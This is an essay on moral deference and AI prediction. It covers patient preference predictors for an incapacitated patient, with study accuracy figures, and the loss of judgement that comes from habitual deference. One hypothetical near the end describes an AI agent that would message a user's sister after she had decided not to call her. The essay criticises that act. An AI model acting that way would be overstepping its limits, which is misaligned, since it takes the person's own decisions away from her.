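Many people who would defer to a wine merchant are uneasy about deferring on moral questions. The philosopher Alison Hills describes Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat. A trustworthy friend tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it without considering why. Hills thinks Eleanor may know that it is wrong but doesn't understand why, so she can't explain it or work out what it implies about wearing leather. If she gives up meat, she won't be responding to whatever makes eating it wrong. *Limitations of Computational Morality* quotes a similar remark by Sven Nyholm, that using AI to act as if one were more intelligent is easier than becoming more intelligent.

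Enoch defends moral deference by pointing to the people who would suffer from a mistake. Suppose you have to vote on whether your country should go to war, and you know that a friend judges such questions better than you do. If you rely on your own judgement, you expose other people to a greater risk of being wronged so that you can make up your own mind. This is a strong reply when other people would bear the risk. It is also compatible with Hills's view of understanding, since Eleanor could stop eating meat today and keep thinking about why she should.

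Finding a reliable moral adviser is a further problem. The philosopher Sarah McGrath points out that people can check a weather forecaster's record against the weather, but have no independent way to check a moral expert's. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist's verdicts on sample cases. It could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so at best it predicted what its own trainer would advise. A modern chatbot has learned from far more people, but this doesn't show which of them were right. It can give its reasons, though, and if Mara finds them convincing, she no longer needs to defer to it.

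### A patient who cannot be asked

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped at home. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial nutrition and hydration. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

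In many countries, relatives are supposed to make the decision that the patient would have made, even if the relatives themselves would prefer something else. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the question of what the patient would have decided from the moral claim that relatives should follow that decision. A prediction can help only with answering the question.

Relatives predict which treatments a patient would want less accurately than one might hope. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports a review of 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in imagined situations, and their representatives, mostly relatives, tried to predict their answers. Across 2,595 pairs of patients and representatives, about 68% of the predictions were correct. Representatives chosen by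 the patients did no better than the next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy.

Shalowitz and colleagues compared representatives with a crude rule that used no information about the individual. The rule predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse it. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke, Schopp and colleagues trained statistical models on data from 1,811 Swiss people to predict whether someone would want resuscitation.

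| Method of prediction | Test | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' representatives | All 16 studies | 68% |
| Patients' representatives | Scenarios that the crude rule covered | 78.4% |
| Crude rule | The same scenarios | 78.5% |
| Best Swiss model | Whether to resuscitate | 70.6% |

The representatives did better on the scenarios that the rule covered, probably because these were easier. All three Swiss models were more accurate than the people's own partners, but the models made predictions on only one question, and even the best was wrong about 3 people in 10.

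General rules do worst with unusual patients. In one survey, 75% of 1,311 American adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery, so the crude rule is wrong about anyone who would. Earp and colleagues therefore propose a personalised predictor, a language model trained further on the patient's emails, posts, medical records and questionnaire answers. Even if most young women in S's condition would refuse tube feeding, the predictor might predict from her writing that she would want it. It would also estimate how certain she would be and how much say she would want her family to have.

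#### What the predictor could add

Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that if S once told a friend in a message that she would never want to live like this, her family should read the message itself rather than rely on such a predictor. They can see when she wrote it and whether she was joking, and training a model on it would remove that context. If she left nothing relevant, the model will fill the gap with what people generally say and phrase it in her style. Marchegiani would instead have an AI system search her messages and show the family the relevant ones word for word.

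A third possibility is that S never discussed tube feeding but left many weak clues, such as how she talked about her faith or her grandfather's dementia. A model might combine these better than an exhausted family could. But Marchegiani is right that nobody can tell from a fluent answer whether it is based on such clues or on almost nothing. In a later paper, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) suggest that the predictor could cite an old email as its reason. The family would still need to find and read the email, as Marchegiani recommends.

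Another problem is what the system should predict. A patient terrified of needles might have refused an injection she needed. Earp and colleagues say that the predictor should identify treatment that fits her deeper values, not copy a refusal caused by fear. This seems humane, but it means predicting an idealized preference instead of her actual choice. The accuracy figures in the table measure agreement with what people actually said. If a predictor departed from those answers to fit people's deeper values, its score would fall, and nobody could tell whether it had identified those values correctly or applied its designers' values instead.

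Nobody can check the prediction about S directly either. If she dies, nobody can ask her, and if she recovers, the illness may have changed what she wants. Earp and colleagues reply, fairly, that the same is true of her relatives' predictions. Researchers can compare how accurate relatives and predictors are for people who can still answer.

#### Who should decide

Other things may matter besides being right about the patient's wishes. *Artificial Intelligence and Delegated Decision-Making* argues that the legitimacy of such decisions doesn't depend mainly on accurate prediction. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for patients. Twenty-one supported the idea of a predictor, but a common view was that the patient's representatives should decide how to use it. Some also worried that hospitals would use predictors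 to deny expensive care.

S can't judge for herself, so the only alternatives to the prediction are her husband's and parents' own predictions, which can't all be right. If a predictor had proved more accurate than relatives in similar cases, its prediction should count for more than theirs about what she would have wanted. It should count for less if she would have wanted her husband to decide, even if he decided differently from how she would have.

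It would be better to use the predictor before a person falls ill. Earp and colleagues mention a suggestion that it could draft her instructions for future care, which she would correct while she still could. Once she approved the draft, it would be a statement of her wishes and no longer just a prediction. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) describes people training an AI agent to make such decisions for them. Across different scenarios, their preferences about lifestyle stayed stable, but their goals for treatment and their willingness to trade pain against cost varied more. Some of them may have been forming these preferences as they went along, which is a good reason to work through them before a decision is urgent.

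### A person who can be asked

Unlike S, Mara can hear a prediction, question it and reject it. Suppose a well-tested system predicts a 90% chance that she will be glad tomorrow if she phones her sister tonight. Mara is reluctant, partly because she expects the call to go badly. The system's forecast should count for more than hers if it has usually been more accurate. But she may know that her sister is waiting for hospital results tonight and doesn't want to talk. She may also think that she owes her sister a call whether or not it makes her glad.

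A prediction can therefore outweigh Mara's judgement in her own thinking without entitling anyone to overrule her. On a question of fact, such as whether she will enjoy a film, the system's prediction should outweigh her judgement if the system has a better record on such questions and she has no important information that it lacks. If she still decides not to phone her sister, the system shouldn't send her sister a message, even if it is right that Mara would be glad. Somebody else has to decide for S, but Mara can decide for herself, and an agent that sent the message would be making that decision for her.

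In some cases, a prediction should outweigh Mara's own judgement. She might have asked the system in advance to hold her to a decision, as a gambler asks a casino to turn him away. If she is about to drink petrol that she thinks is gin and there is no time to warn her, someone should take the glass, since she would be furious if they didn't. A prediction that she would prefer something else after years of reflection is a much weaker reason to overrule her, since she can't confirm it and may never come to agree.

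### Many sound decisions to defer

Even if Mara is right to accept each piece of advice, accepting all of it could harm her over time. Thomas A. Smith, a legal scholar at the University of San Diego, makes this argument in his 2026 essay *The Death of Judgment?*, introduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026). Smith argues that it is often rational to defer to advice that is reliably better than one's own judgement, but that someone who does so throughout a career may lose the ability to judge. The danger is greater in institutions that ask people to justify themselves only when they depart from a recommendation. Kant thought people depended on others' guidance because they lacked courage. Smith thinks urging people to judge for themselves won't help here, because each decision to defer was sound.

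In a hypothetical example, a doctor gets 75% of difficult diagnoses right and a system gets 85% right. Deferring to the system raises her accuracy by 10 percentage points. After several years of deferring, with little practice, she would get only 60% right on her own. Deferring now raises her accuracy by 25 points, so she has even more reason to do it. A hospital that checks only results will see 85% throughout. It will notice her loss of skill when the system breaks down or makes a mistake she would once have caught.

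How fast people lose such abilities has to be measured, and it probably varies by skill. CFA Institute cites a 2026 economic model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar in which people rely on automated recommendations instead of developing their own understanding, and society becomes less able to produce new knowledge. The model shows how this could happen, but it doesn't establish that it is happening.

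Refusing good advice can also do harm. If the doctor ignores the system to stay in practice, 10 more of every 100 patients with difficult cases will get the wrong diagnosis, and they haven't agreed to take that risk for the sake of her skills. She could instead write down her own diagnosis before looking at the system's, or practise on old cases. Both take time, but neither requires her to act on the worse answer. Some skills may also not be worth keeping, such as speed at long division, which few people regret losing.

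Smith gives different reasons for preserving human judgement in private and public decisions. Someone deciding about her own life can judge for herself how much taking part in the decision matters, whereas a person subject to an official's decision has a claim to one made by an office that can answer for it. A judge who uses a machine's analysis must therefore adopt it as her own, not merely sign it. Harari describes applicants for loans or jobs who ask why they were refused and are told only that the algorithm rejected them, which doesn't answer their question even if the refusal was correct.

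Smith also warns that, before any official exercises judgement, a system that prepares the record of a case can determine which questions come up. Similarly, an assistant that tells Mara about new videos every evening but never mentions her sister can influence what she does, even if all its predictions are accurate and she makes every decision herself.

In her own affairs, Mara can reasonably let a system choose her films and wine but keep the decision about her sister for herself. But relying on a system to work out what she wants differs from relying on a calculator, which gives the right answer even if no one can still do long division by hand. The system learns what Mara would endorse partly from the occasions when she thinks things over. If she stops doing that, it can only predict from what she used to think or from choices it made for her.
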